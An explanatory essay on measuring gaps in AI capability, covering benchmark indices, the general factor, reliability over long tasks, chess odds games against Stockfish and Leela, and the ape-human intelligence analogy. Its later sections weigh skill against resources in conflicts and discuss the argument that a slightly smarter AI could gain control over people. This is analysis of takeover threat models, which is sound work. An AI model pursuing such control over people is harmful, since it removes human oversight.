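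A similar lag can have very different economic consequences. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's open model R1 for economically valuable work, despite the sensation it caused in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, both from 2026, can do many of the programming and other multi-step tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Yet by Epoch's measure, the average lag was three months for the period that includes R1 and four months in early 2026. If Cloutier and colleagues are right, open models became commercially useful because they passed the level customers needed, not because they got closer to the leading models.

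Measurements of working speed avoid some of the problems with revenue. In METR's studies, developers were at first 20 percent slower with AI help and later 20 percent faster. If this means that a ten-hour job first took 12 hours with AI and later took 8, developers using AI became 1.5 times as fast, a much smaller gain than the fivefold growth in the longest time horizons.

The critic suggests several reasons why the two might differ. Developers may have used the first gains to make their work more pleasant instead of finishing sooner. AI tools may make people feel productive while making it harder to write good software. Or earlier models may already have been good enough to change how developers work, but the products and habits needed to use them took time to develop. In that case, developers could keep getting faster for months even if the models didn't improve.

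## Whether general capability is one dimension

An index score or a time horizon places every AI system on a single scale, but which of two systems is ahead can depend on how much weight each skill gets. Suppose system A scores 90 on a mathematics test and 40 on a vision test, and system B scores 60 and 80. B is almost 8 percent ahead if both tests count equally (70 against 65), but A is 25 percent ahead if mathematics counts four times as much as vision (80 against 64). The two systems tie when mathematics has four-sevenths of the weight. The right weights depend on what the speaker wants from a system, so they can't be found by more testing.

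### Ahead whatever the weights

Some comparisons don't need weights. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. A system C that scores 95 in mathematics and 85 in vision dominates both A and B, so it ranks first as long as each test has some weight. Checking for dominance requires only an ordinal scale for each skill, because it doesn't involve adding mathematics points to vision points. For the same reason, it shows only which system is ahead, not by how much. C's lead over A is 38 percent with equal weights and 16 percent when mathematics counts four times as much as vision.

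Dominance would be rare if skills were unrelated. If either system were equally likely to be better at each of ten skills, one would dominate the other in about one pair out of 512. Among the leading models, comparing just one skill alongside an overall score can be enough to rule out dominance. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the full Epoch index but slightly behind on software engineering, so neither dominated the other if those estimates were right.

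Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, accept that a general score depends on weights. They define a model's generality as its average performance over a stated distribution of tasks, without assuming any underlying "intelligence" that produces the performance. They point out that of two systems with the same average, one may fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. They therefore want evaluators to look at how success falls as tasks get harder, and propose a second formula that rewards a narrow spread of successes along the difficulty scale. This formula can't replace a measure of capability, because a more capable system can score lower. If a system solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it, doubling that level lowers its score by about 65 percent.

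### The general factor in people

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. He proposed that a general ability, which he called *g*, explains the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews later research, which has found these positive correlations across many populations and sets of tests. General factors calculated from different sets of tests correlate with one another at more than 0.95. Psychologists now usually place *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and many narrow abilities below those.

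One common way to extract a general factor is principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. The second accounts for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. With two tests, the first component accounts for half the variation if the tests are uncorrelated, 90 percent if they correlate at 0.8, and all of it if they correlate perfectly. In human tests, according to Krakauer, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent.

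A general factor can arise without a single general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. If there are 100 unrelated small abilities and each test uses a random 60 of them, two tests share 36 on average and correlate at about 0.6. That is enough to produce a general factor. Another theory is that improvement in one ability helps others develop. Both theories predict the same positive correlations as a single general ability would, so the correlations justify a summary score but don't show what causes them.

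### The same pattern among AI models

AI benchmarks also correlate with each other. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Part of this agreement comes from mixing old and new models, since a model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

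In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) analysed two public leaderboards, the larger with 1,232 models, and found that one factor accounted for 85 percent of the variation in scores. The factor correlated only moderately with model size, at 0.48. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac later found a share of 66 percent among 591 models, and that they preferred to call what the factor measures "achievement" rather than "intelligence".

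These shares are hard to compare because they depend on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component accounts for 75 percent of the variation in two tests, 60 percent in five and 51 percent in forty. The shares also depend on how much the test-takers differ. Reading and arithmetic scores correlate more strongly across a school of 6- to 16-year-olds than within a single class, because older children do better at both. Pooling several years of AI models has a similar effect, so a larger share among models than among people doesn't show that models have a more general kind of ability.

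### What is left after the first component

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham examined the data behind the Epoch index. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as a measure of general capability should. The second was high for models that did better on agentic tasks (multi-step tasks such as operating a computer) than their general level, and low for models that did relatively well at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values on the second component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

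Burnham calls the second component borderline significant because it is only about as large as expected from random data. He also had to estimate missing scores from the scores of similar models. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found related differences by comparing each model's actual scores with the scores its index value predicts. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

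Krakauer claims that the general factor has weakened. He collected the scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, though 58 percent of the scores are missing, and grouped the models by release date. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. That share fell to 80 percent for models released in the following months and to 64 percent for those released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived.

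The fall to 64 percent is weak evidence because the last group contains only four models. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models on four benchmarks, which destroys any real relation between the benchmarks, the first component still accounted for 64 percent or more in about one in twenty shuffles. With only four models, a figure that high would arise by chance more often. Krakauer acknowledges that the group is too small to test and calls the second dimension suggestive. None of the tests he could run found a significant second factor.

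Better data show a smaller fall in the share, from 92 to 77 percent, on five benchmarks with seven models in each of the first two periods. Krakauer attributes this to companies adopting different designs and specialising. His tests confirm that each period had a general factor, but they don't check whether the two shares differ by more than chance. The second period was also only about half as long as the first, so its models may have been closer in overall ability, which would lower the share even if no company had specialised.

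His strongest result favours a general factor. Across the 19 models with complete scores on the five benchmarks, the first component accounts for 90 percent of the variation. After he removes the steady rise in scores over time, it still accounts for 77 percent, and every pair of benchmarks remains positively correlated. The factor therefore reflects more than newer models being better at everything.

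Krakauer also subtracts the general factor and looks at what remains. The ten correlations between benchmarks then average −0.24, and seven are negative. He concludes that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But the subtraction alone would produce an average of about −0.25. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the factor, so what is left of a model's five scores has to add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its general level on one benchmark must be below it on others. The individual pairs are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with doctoral-level science questions, as does school arithmetic with short programming exercises.

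### Why the factor in models may not be the factor in people

A general factor describes differences within the group that took the tests. A skill that everyone in the group has to the same degree doesn't affect it, however important the skill is. Krakauer notes that AI developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train their models on overlapping data, and optimise them for benchmarks they know. None of this has a close parallel when psychologists test a sample of people.

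Even if one number describes people perfectly and one number describes models perfectly, the two groups may have no common scale. Here are invented scores for three of each:

| | Science test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 30 | 90 |
| Person 2 | 40 | 92 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 94 |
| Model 1 | 70 | 30 |
| Model 2 | 80 | 50 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 70 |

The two tests correlate perfectly among the models and among the people. But every model scores higher than every person on science and lower on puzzles. With equal weights, Model 3 is 11 percent ahead of Person 3. If puzzles count three times as much as science, Person 3 is ahead by 11 percent.

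Real results show a similar split. In 2026 a policy research group added human test-takers to an index built like Epoch's. On one set of hard science questions, skilled people without training in the subject scored 22 percent, slightly worse than guessing, while the best model scored about 95 percent. On abstract visual puzzles, most people scored close to full marks and many models did badly. No single index can produce both rankings, so the group estimated four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. This version was much better than a one-ability version at predicting scores the group had held back.

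At the end of August 2026, the group's estimates put the best models above every category of people, including committees of experts, in scientific knowledge, but below human experts at abstract puzzles. These results are tentative because only 6 percent of the possible scores were available and the group had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Four of the ten runs also placed the human categories differently. Still, the four-way split shows why a model's position among models can't be read as an IQ, which is a position among people.

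### A percentage of a human checklist

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, avoid this problem by starting with human abilities. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both range of abilities and proficiency. They take ten broad abilities from the hierarchy psychologists use for people, break them into narrower ones, and test AI systems on each. Every broad ability is worth 10 percent of the total.

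| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

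The total score is the percentage of a list that a system completed. GPT-5's score of 57 percent does not mean that it has 57 percent of a person's intelligence or can do 57 percent of a person's work. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the score does not directly predict automation.

The scores depend on how the abilities are divided. If storing and retrieving memories counted as one ability, making nine in all, GPT-5 would score 61 percent and GPT-4 would score 28 percent. GPT-5 is at least as good as GPT-4 at all ten abilities, so no choice of weights could put it behind, but different weights could make its lead almost any size. With equal weights, GPT-5's total is 111 percent higher than GPT-4's. If only general knowledge counted, it would be 12.5 percent higher.

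The list also can't measure a lead beyond the human level. GPT-5 already scores the full 10 percent for mathematics, so a model that could prove theorems no person has proved would get the same score. Two systems that both scored 100 percent overall might differ enormously in capability.

### Penalising weak abilities

GPT-5's total is more than half the maximum although the model scored nothing at storing long-term memories. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. He thinks a general system must be competent at everything essential, because a serious weakness in memory or reasoning limits what the rest of the system can do. He therefore uses a family of averages that differ in how heavily they penalise low scores:

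average = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is lower still when the scores are uneven. For system A, with scores of 90 and 40, the geometric mean is √(90 × 40) = √3,600 = 60, five points below the ordinary average. B's scores are more even, so B loses less:

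| Average | A (90, 40) | B (60, 80) | B ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65 | 70 | 8 percent |
| Geometric | 60 | 69.3 | 15 percent |
| Harmonic | 55.4 | 68.6 | 24 percent |

Fourati takes the mean of all these averages from p = −1 to p = 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 percent and GPT-5's from 58 to 24 percent (his figure for GPT-5's ordinary average is one point higher than the published total). GPT-5's score is about twice GPT-4's on the ordinary average and more than three times GPT-4's on Fourati's measure.

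A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The result then depends on the number he picks. With the scores in the table above, GPT-5's geometric mean is 39 if we replace its zero for storing memories with 1 percent, 24 if we use 0.01 percent and 15 if we use 0.0001 percent. If GPT-5 had scored 30 percent for storing memories instead, its ordinary average would rise by only three points, to 60, while its geometric mean would rise to 54.

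Fourati defends his measure by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles on which versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent. His measure gives GPT-5 24 percent, which is closer to those scores than 58 percent is. This is weak support, because the measure and the benchmark count different things, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed how closely they matched.

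Whether to penalize a system for weak abilities depends on the work. The weakest ability may determine the result of a job that needs every ability at once, but a weakness matters much less if another program can supply the missing ability. For example, a model that stores no memories of its own can still keep notes in a file, as GPT-6 Astra did when ARC Prize tested it on puzzle games. Krakauer compares testing such a model without its tools to testing a literate person who is forbidden to write anything down.

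### When results go in circles

An average at least gives an order once somebody has chosen the weights. Direct contests may not give one at all. *ELSPR* (2025) describes how this can happen when an AI model acts as judge and compares written answers two at a time. Suppose there are three answers, and the judge prefers whichever is better on two of three criteria:

| | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
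|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | best | middle | worst |
| Answer B | middle | worst | best |
| Answer C | worst | best | middle |

A beats B on rigour and vividness, B beats C on rigour and richness, and C beats A on vividness and richness. Each answer has one win and one loss, so an Elo or Bradley–Terry rating gives all three the same strength and predicts that each has a 50% chance of winning any contest, although the judge's preference is certain in every pair. No other set of ratings would fit the results either, because the preferences form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

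Such circles occur when people rank AI models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) notes that critics have faulted both rating systems because comparisons between models often don't fit a single order. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found circles among whole models as well as single answers. Many evaluators compare every model with one fixed opponent, and the ranking then depends heavily on which opponent they choose. Having every model face every other gives a more stable ranking, but the ratings average out the circles.

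The judge can also cause a circle in the results. Its verdict can depend on which answer it reads first, and it may be inconsistent when two answers are nearly equal. So a circle is a reason to check the judge before concluding that the models have different strengths.

### What a single index still predicts

Despite these exceptions, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* defends using one number because it predicts scores well on most benchmarks that have enough data. A single number can be a useful summary even if a system is not equally capable at every task.

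How well this defence works depends on the size of the gap. Suppose each system's score on a skill is its general level plus or minus a specialisation, and that specialisations are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 5 points. The table shows how often B beats A if B's general level is higher:

| B's lead in general level | Chance that B is better at a given skill | Chance that B is better at all ten skills |
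|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 61 percent | less than 1 percent |
| 10 points | 92 percent | 44 percent |
| 20 points | 99.8 percent | 98 percent |

If model B leads model A by 20 points on an index, B is better at almost every skill. If B leads by only 2 points, A is still better at about four skills in ten, and a buyer would do better to look at the particular skills. An index is therefore more trustworthy for comparing models several years apart than for comparing the top two models of the same month.

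It is less clear whether a single number will keep summarising capability well. Burnham describes two possible explanations for why it has so far. In what he calls the deep world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the contingent world, abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers invest in all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. He sees Claude as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though that training might also carry over to other tasks.

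In the deep world, a lead on today's benchmarks should extend to tasks that nobody has tested, but in the contingent world it may extend only to what developers have chosen to train. A laboratory could then get far ahead in one field without improving in the others. Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual to see whether the results follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't easily tell what would be unusual.

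## How a small difference in skill becomes a large difference in results

A lead in one skill can produce almost any difference in results, depending on the work or the contest. In some settings, a system that is half a percentage point more reliable finishes twelve times as much work, while in others a large difference in skill barely shows in the results.

### Chains of steps

Suppose a job consists of many steps and a single mistake ruins it. System A gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and system B 99.5 percent of the time. Each system's chance of finishing the job is its success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

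| Steps in the job | A finishes | B finishes | B finishes more often by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 1.05 |
| 69 | 50% | 71% | 1.4 |
| 138 | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 12 |

B makes half as many mistakes, so it gets twice as far before its chance of finishing falls to one half.

This mechanism works only if each mistake ruins the job and mistakes are unrelated to one another. If A notices and repairs half of its mistakes, it is as reliable as B. The gap also shrinks if anyone can see at once that a job has failed and easily start again. A then needs four attempts on average to finish a 138-step job, only twice as many as B.

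The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea to METR's time horizons. He suggested that an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element, and its 50 percent time horizon is its half-life:

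chance of success = (1/2)^(task length ÷ horizon)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A system with a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work has only a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work. High reliability is possible only on very short tasks. A system that succeeds on 50 percent of one-hour tasks would succeed on 80 percent of 19-minute tasks, 90 percent of 9-minute tasks and 99 percent of 52-second tasks.

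Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, proposes a different reason why long tasks are hard: they are more likely to contain one especially hard subtask. In his model, we draw a set of random numbers for the task, with more numbers for a longer task, and another set for the AI system, with more numbers for a more capable system. The system succeeds if its highest number is above the task's highest. Every number is equally likely to be the highest of all, so with 60 numbers for the system and 480 for the task, the system's chance is 60 in 540, or 11 percent. In general,

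odds of success = horizon ÷ task length

This is METR's curve with α = 1. It is also a Bradley–Terry contest between the system and the task.

The two models agree about a system's chances near its horizon and disagree about long tasks. Here are their predictions for two systems, one with a horizon of one hour and one with a horizon of two hours:

| Task length | Ord's model, 1-hour horizon | Ord's model, 2-hour horizon | Hilton's model, 1-hour horizon | Hilton's model, 2-hour horizon |
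|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 97% | 91% | 95% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 71% | 50% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 6.3% | 11% | 20% |

Doubling the time horizon multiplies the success rate on an eight-hour task by 16 in Ord's model and by 1.8 in Hilton's. How much a lead in time horizon helps on long tasks therefore depends on why systems fail.

### How to tell the two models apart

Both models fit METR's published curves about equally well, so the curves don't show which is more accurate. Hilton's model predicts a slope (α) of 1 for every system. In METR's early data, the slopes of 14 AI models ran from 0.71 to 1.13, and most were slightly below 1, as expected if task times are noisy measures of difficulty. Hilton points out that Ord's model doesn't allow for recovery from small errors, and that his own ignores failures on every subtask except the hardest. Ord replied that he saw the constant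 failure rate as a first approximation for other models to improve on.

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted the more flexible Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task. The failure rate fell for every AI system, and it fell faster for people. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his constant-rate model. But the Weibull curve fits the data no better than METR's curve, and the two differ greatly at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve makes the 99 percent horizon only one-twentieth as long.

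*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) then proved that such curves cannot show whether the failure rate falls during a task. If half of all tasks have a half-life of 20 minutes and the other half have a half-life of three hours, the system succeeds on 46 percent of one-hour tasks and 32 percent of two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, the second figure would be 21 percent. The system's failure rate never changes during a task, but it seems to fall because most of the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

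Repeating the same tasks gives more information. Take tasks of a length at which a system succeeds half the time. If they all have the same failure rate, the system will succeed on both of two attempts at a task 25 percent of the time. In Hilton's model, if the hardest subtask is equally hard at every attempt, the figure is 33 percent. But a constant-rate model with the right mix of easy and hard tasks also gives 33 percent, so this test can reject the simplest version of Ord's model without rejecting his general idea.

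Zhao derives a broader rule that if the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance of succeeding in both of two attempts at a task equals the chance of succeeding in one attempt at a task twice as long. For a typical leading model in METR's data, the task with the matching chance was only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Taken at face value, this means that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, the opposite of Hamilton's result. But the inference rests on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that repeated runs differ only by chance. The pattern also disappears in METR's newer data if one keeps only the tasks on which METR timed people, and it could also arise because difficulty for an AI system grows faster than the time a person needs.

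The most direct test would vary the length of a single task. Suppose a system succeeds 80 percent of the time on one subtask, and a tester strings together ten subtasks of the same difficulty. If the failure rate is constant, the system finishes all ten only 11 percent of the time. If success depends only on the hardest subtask, the system still finishes close to 80 percent of the time, because all ten are equally hard.

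### Repeated contests

A chess player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent scores 64 percent against them. If there are no draws, the stronger player wins a best-of-11 match 83 percent of the time and a best-of-101 match about 99.8 percent of the time. Longer matches favor the stronger player because luck evens out over many games and the skill advantage remains.

A very small advantage reliably decides a match only when the match is very long. A player who wins 51 percent of games wins a best-of-101 match only 58 percent of the time, and would need a match of about 6,800 games to have a 95 percent chance of winning.

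The calculation assumes many separate games of equal importance, and a weaker player who doesn't learn from them. If everything depends on one game, the stronger player still loses 36 percent of the time. The stronger player almost always collects all the money if it goes to the winner of a 101-game match, but collects 64 percent of it on average if each game has its own prize, however many games they play.

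### Winner-take-all prizes and thresholds

A single contest can have the same effect if the prize can't be divided and luck plays little part. Suppose two laboratories race for a patent, and one needs 100 days and the other 99. If luck plays no part, the faster laboratory always gets the patent, although it is only 1 percent faster. If each laboratory's finishing time varies randomly with a standard deviation of ten days, the faster one wins only 53 percent of the time, so winning is weak evidence of being the better laboratory, even though the winner still gets the whole patent.

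A threshold can turn a small difference in skill into a large difference in results even without competition. Suppose a job requires ten skills, and system A has nine of them while system B has all ten. B has 11 percent more of the skills, but only B can do the job. A's first nine skills didn't improve its results at this job, and an eleventh skill wouldn't improve B's.

A threshold is sharp only if there is no partial credit and no substitute for the missing skill. Someone who knows five digits of a safe's six-digit code can open it by trying at most ten codes. If the safe locks permanently after one wrong attempt, their chance of opening it is 10 percent. A person can also remove B's advantage by helping A with the one skill it lacks.

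### Compounding

Suppose two firms start at the same size, and one grows by 20 percent a year and the other by 22 percent. After 50 years, the second firm is only 2.3 times as large as the first. Both have grown enormously, but the ratio of their sizes grows by just 1.7 percent a year (1.22 ÷ 1.20 ≈ 1.017), so the second firm takes about 139 years to become ten times as large as the first.

A small difference in growth rates therefore takes a long time to produce a large gap. If the faster firm grew by 40 percent a year instead of 22, while the other still grew by 20, it would be ten times as large after 15 years. The gap also widens sooner when growth compounds over shorter cycles. Growth of 22 against 20 percent a month produces the ratio of 2.3 in about four years. All these results require the faster side to keep reinvesting its gains at the same rate for the whole period, and the slower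 side not to copy what makes it faster.

### What holds results together

Luck narrows the gap in results, but it has less effect over a long series. If a coin toss decides half of the games in the earlier match, the stronger player wins 57 percent of games instead of 64. That player still wins a best-of-101 match 92 percent of the time.

A ceiling on performance has a more lasting effect. In noughts and crosses, anyone who plays carefully can draw against a perfect opponent, so extra skill beyond that point is useless. Chess between the strongest programs comes close to this, because most games are drawn (Joshi, 2025, *Search-contempt*). A program can therefore win more than twice as often as it loses and still lead by fewer than 20 Elo points.

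Bottlenecks limit how much a faster system can speed up a project. If programming takes half the time in a project and approvals take the other half, a system that programs ten times as fast makes the whole project about 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast programming would only make the project twice as fast.

Resources can also make up for a lack of skill, though how much depends on the rules. Suppose two gamblers play until one has all the chips. The better player wins 64 percent of rounds but starts with 5 chips against 95. If they bet one chip a round, the better player has a 94 percent chance of winning the game. If they instead bet as much in each round as the player with fewer chips has, that chance falls to 15 percent, because a single early loss takes all of the better player's chips.

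### An amateur against Stockfish

In chess, a stronger player can give odds, which means starting without some of their pieces. This makes it possible to measure how much material makes up for a given lack of skill. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried this against Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3,549. The best human player's rating was 2,853. The blogger estimated his own at about 1,100, which would give him about one win in 1.3 million games with equal pieces.

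He played on the website Lichess, with Stockfish at its highest level and calculating for about a second per move. A pawn is usually counted as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king.

| Stockfish plays without | Points | Result for titotal | Rating he would need for this with equal pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
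| a knight | 39 to 36 | lost every game (a few games) | no estimate |
| a rook | 39 to 34 | first draw after about 20 games, first win about 30 games later | about 2,750 |
| two bishops | 39 to 33 | two wins, two losses | about 3,549 |
| a queen | 39 to 30 | lost one game out of ten | about 3,900 |

On these estimates, the extra queen was worth about 2,800 rating points to him and the two bishops about 2,450. But the samples are very small. Two wins in four games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 7 to 93 percent, or about 450 rating points either way. The rook estimate also looks low, since a 2 percent win rate against Stockfish corresponds to a rating of about 2,870.

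An extra piece isn't worth a fixed number of rating points. A rook is worth only one point less in material than two bishops, but titotal won about 50 percent of his games with two extra bishops and 2 percent with an extra rook. He explains that a rook starts in the corner and usually matters only late in the game, so at first he was playing Stockfish on nearly equal terms. With an extra queen, he avoided risks and exchanged pieces whenever he could. Exchanging all the knights and bishops changed the material count from 39 against 30 to 27 against 18, which raised his advantage from 30 to 50 percent and left Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps.

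A handicap is also worth more to a player who knows how to use it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who thinks an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster) and about 600 to a player rated 1,800. He thinks it is worth perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will probably lose a piece by accident anyway.

### Programs that expect mistakes

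One objection to the experiment is that it involved a single player and few games. A more serious one is that nobody designed Stockfish to give odds. It picks its moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best replies. It therefore avoids a trap that a perfect player would see through, even against an amateur who would fall for it. *Search-contempt* shows how much this can matter. Joshi had Leela Chess Zero, another strong program, play without its queen against a fixed opponent:

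| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, more calculation eventually made the program worse at winning from behind, because the search modeled the opponent as calculating just as deeply. Joshi's method predicts the opponent's replies with a brief search and then keeps them fixed, so they still include human-like mistakes when the program searches more deeply for its own moves.

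Volunteers have used this method in a family of Leela programs that play odds games on Lichess. Kaufman, who runs them on his home computers, describes their training in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. The volunteers further trained strong existing networks on 100,000 to 500,000 games, typically between a normal Leela and programs that imitate human players.

LeelaQueenOdds is far harder to beat than Stockfish when each plays without its queen. Kaufman reports in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that in blitz games of March and April 2025, with three minutes per player and two extra seconds per move, a person needed a Lichess rating of 2,767 to break even with LeelaQueenOdds when it had the first move. titotal's Lichess blitz rating was 1,200. The Elo formula would give him roughly one win in 8,000 games against LeelaQueenOdds, while he won nine in ten against Stockfish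 with the same extra queen. The formula is unreliable for such large differences, and slower games would suit him better, but his 90 percent win rate clearly depended on how Stockfish plays.

Leela's programs have also beaten very strong players. In mid-2025 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a blitz match 14–2 to Leela playing without a knight, and another 9.5–4.5 to Leela playing without a rook (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. His one-minute games against LeelaQueenOdds ended in a tie overall.

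The most recent results are from March 2026, when Leela gave up its queen for the opponent's knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. The program scored over 86 percent in its first 300 games against strong players, so the organiser allowed slightly slower games. Several grandmasters and nine international masters still fell well short. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is over 2,700, finished ahead, by 20 to 14. The next best score was 25 to 32.

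Thinking time changes the results as much as the pieces do. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares two sets of games in which Leela played without a rook:

| Human thinking time | Average human rating | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Rating that matches Leela's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2,714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2,909 |
| 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 2,166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2,321 |

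Leela played at blitz speed in both. Giving people more time lowered its performance by almost 600 points. Kaufman thinks about 500 of those points reflect how much better people generally play in slow games. Even with 90 minutes, nobody beat Leela with less than 97 percent accuracy, as Lichess measures it. Some of the people who lost played with 90 to 92 percent accuracy.

These reports come from people who work on the programs, and some of the casual results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that players stop or choose a smaller handicap once they start winning, but keep trying while they are losing. Players may also copy Leela's fast pace and make more mistakes. These effects matter less in the prize matches, and neither plausibly explains the whole difference between Stockfish's results and Leela's.

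Leela can't overcome every handicap. One reader who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess beat it after about nine attempts when Leela started without its bishops and knights. The reader knew general advice from chess books, such as exchanging pieces when ahead. Once Leela had only a few pieces left, the reader could check each of its possible moves for danger.

### From chess to other contests

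The more capable side doesn't always win, since both titotal and the beginner won games. Leela's results show that a large material advantage doesn't make the weaker side safe. But neither set of games gives an exchange rate between skill and resources that we could apply elsewhere. Even within chess, the rate changes with the program's training, the human's skill and the time limit.

titotal acknowledges that real conflicts involve secrets, new technology, betrayal and many more possible strategies, and thinks that these favour the more intelligent side. On the other hand, he points out that the difference in resources can be far greater than a queen. Chess also forces the players to take turns, so a player who thinks a thousand times as fast still gets only one move at a time. A chess player who is short of pieces can't hide, find allies or postpone the game until the position improves.

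Losing a chess game also does almost no harm. titotal first beat Stockfish playing without a rook after about 50 attempts, and he could study his mistakes along the way. If he had been allowed only one game, he would almost certainly have lost. Leela practiced even more, playing hundreds of thousands of games against imitations of its human opponents. In a conflict that happens once, the more capable side might have no comparable practice, unless it could build an equally good imitation of the people it faced.

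## What the gaps between apes, ordinary people and geniuses show

Chimpanzees are among our closest relatives, yet their survival now depends largely on what people do. Some people who worry about advanced AI argue that if a small difference in brains gave humans control over other apes, an AI system slightly more intelligent than people could gain similar control over us. This argument depends on how we measure the two differences.

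### One percent of DNA

In his essay *The Cosmic Perspective* (2007), the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson imagined a life-form whose brainpower is to ours as ours is to a chimpanzee's. Its toddlers would learn multivariable calculus, and its researchers would study Stephen Hawking because he was slightly cleverer than other humans. The essay gives no percentage, but *Neil Tyson Explores the World of Primates* (2017), on the website of Tyson's radio show StarTalk, describes a popular video in which he traces the intelligence gap between humans and chimpanzees to a difference of roughly 1 percent in DNA. A viewer who retold the talk in *Neil deGrasse A Fascinatingly Disturbing Thought* went further and described humans as one percent "more advanced" than chimpanzees.

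A percentage difference in DNA does not measure a difference in ability, because DNA is an input to building a brain. Suppose a chess program is a million characters long. Changing one plus sign to a minus sign could make it choose moves that lose its own pieces, although only 0.0001 percent of the text would differ. Rewriting all the programmers' comments might change a third of the text without affecting any move.

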